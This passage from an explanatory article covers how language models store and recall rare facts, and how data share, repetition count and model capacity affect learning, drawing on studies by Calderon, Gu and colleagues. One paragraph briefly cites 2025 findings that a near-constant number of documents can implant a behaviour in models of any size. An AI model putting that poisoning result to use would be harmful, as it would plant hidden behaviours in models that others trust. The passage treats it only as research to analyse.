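| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9% | 9% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 produced a smaller share of the known facts about obscure entities than about the most popular ones, but a larger share of what it produced was correct (69% against 62%). DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on obscure entities by both measures, a difference that a single accuracy score would not show.

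A model may fail to produce a rare fact because it never stored the fact or because it cannot retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as *known* if the model could usually answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. For example, one question might ask which band first played at a certain club, and another might ask at which club that band first played.

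GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they didn't reason step by step first. The next table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
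| Encoded and recalled, as a share of all facts | 60% | 84% |

The last row is the product of the other two. If the model recalled its encoded rare facts as reliably as its encoded popular ones, the 60% for rare facts would rise to 80%. Encoding rare facts as often as popular ones would raise it only to 63%, so most of the gap between rare and popular facts comes from recall. Reasoning before answering improved recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

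The definitions exaggerate recall failures somewhat, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. The same tests apply to rare and popular facts, so this does not explain the difference between them. A more serious limitation is that even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent compared with much of the web, and developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training. A model may well not have encoded a fact that appears only once, on a little-known website.

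In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the models had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. But failures to recall stored facts became more common as the models stored more. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger helps it store more facts but does not necessarily help it access them.

### Share or count

If learning a fact depends only on how many times a model sees it, a model that sees a fact 3,000 times should learn it even when those appearances are a tiny part of its training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing invented biographies into web text. Each biography gave five facts about a person, such as a birth date and an employer, in varying sentences.

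A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens of text that included 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when they made up 10–25% of the text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy was still close to zero after training on 512 billion tokens, when the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model also failed to learn the biographies at a 20% share after seeing each one about 200 times.

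The biographies made up a fifth of the text, but they were divided among 320,000 people, so any one person appeared only about once in 170 million tokens. The 70-million-weight model learned most of the biographies when they made up a larger share of the text, so it had enough capacity to store them.

If only the count mattered, halving the share would double the training time needed. This roughly held for shares above 40%. Below 40%, training time grew much faster, possibly faster than exponentially in 1 divided by the share.

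Gu and colleagues explain this by how a model should divide limited capacity. Suppose a fact comes up with frequency f. Using one bit of capacity to store part of it lowers the average loss by f. If the loss on web text falls as A/M^α with capacity M, using the same bit for web text lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1). The model should therefore store the fact only if

f > αA/M^(α+1)

This resembles the ranking of features by utility, with bits in place of directions. It predicts that the threshold frequency falls as a power of model size. With α = 0.283, measured on the web text, the exponent should be 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152 in an experiment with biographies that appeared at different frequencies. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare.

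The theory also predicts that discarding some of the facts can help, because the remaining ones then appear more often. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up as much as 30% of its training data. When the researchers kept a random half of the biographies but left their share of the training data unchanged, accuracy rose to 37%. Accuracy was 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but almost zero when they kept 62.5%. With real Wikipedia biographies, adding compact restatements of the key facts increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

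Capacity may be only part of the explanation. A lower share also means a longer gap between repetitions, and in the OLMo experiments, long gaps hindered learning even when count and share stayed the same. Discarding half of the biographies doubles each remaining person's share, but it also halves the gap. The choice of optimiser matters too, so a threshold measured with one may not hold for another.

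The interference results and these thresholds suggest that a feature's share of the training data matters, but researchers reported in 2025 that a near-constant number of documents can implant a behaviour in models of several sizes. These findings may be compatible if larger models also train on more data. Suppose a developer makes both the model and its training set ten times as large. By the measured power law, the share needed falls about 14-fold. Because the dataset is ten times as large, the number needed falls only to about 70% (10/14) of what it was.

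Whether the number of examples or their share of the data matters depends on the model's capacity. If a model has spare capacity, more examples help even when their share stays the same or falls, as with the rare words in the larger corpus. If capacity is tight, more data in the same proportions may not help, and the model then needs either a larger share of examples with the feature or more capacity. Huang and colleagues point out that raising the frequency of a chosen task may be more efficient than enlarging the model. For black cows, this is possible only after someone has noticed that the model handles them poorly.

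### Why the tail moves

More data also contains features that were absent before. If striped cows make up one in 10,000 pictures, growing the dataset from 10,000 pictures to a million increases the number of striped cows from about one to about 100, which may be enough to learn from. But the larger set also includes single examples of rarer kinds of cow that appear only once in a million pictures.

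Language contains a great many such patterns. Wang and colleagues attribute this to patterns combining into longer, more specific ones. There are more patterns at each level of combination, but each occurs less often. If every level has twice as many patterns as the one before and each is a quarter as frequent, the frequency of the i-th most common pattern is roughly proportional to 1/i².

For random draws from a list with exactly those frequencies, one can calculate how many patterns appear.

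| Number of draws | Different patterns seen | Seen exactly once | Chance that the next draw is a new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 140 | about 70 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,400 | about 700 | 0.07% |
| 100,000,000 | about 14,000 | about 7,000 | 0.007% |

Half of the patterns in a sample are singletons, meaning they appear only once, however large the sample is. More data turns old singletons into patterns with many examples and adds a larger number of new singletons. The new ones are rarer, so together they account for a smaller share of future examples. More data therefore reduces errors from unfamiliar patterns, even as the number of barely seen patterns grows.

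How quickly those errors shrink depends on the data source. If pattern frequencies fall off more slowly than 1/i², the combined frequency of the rare patterns shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows. If the source contains few patterns, a growing dataset can leave almost none of them rare, as in Feldman's example with only 5,000 subpopulations.
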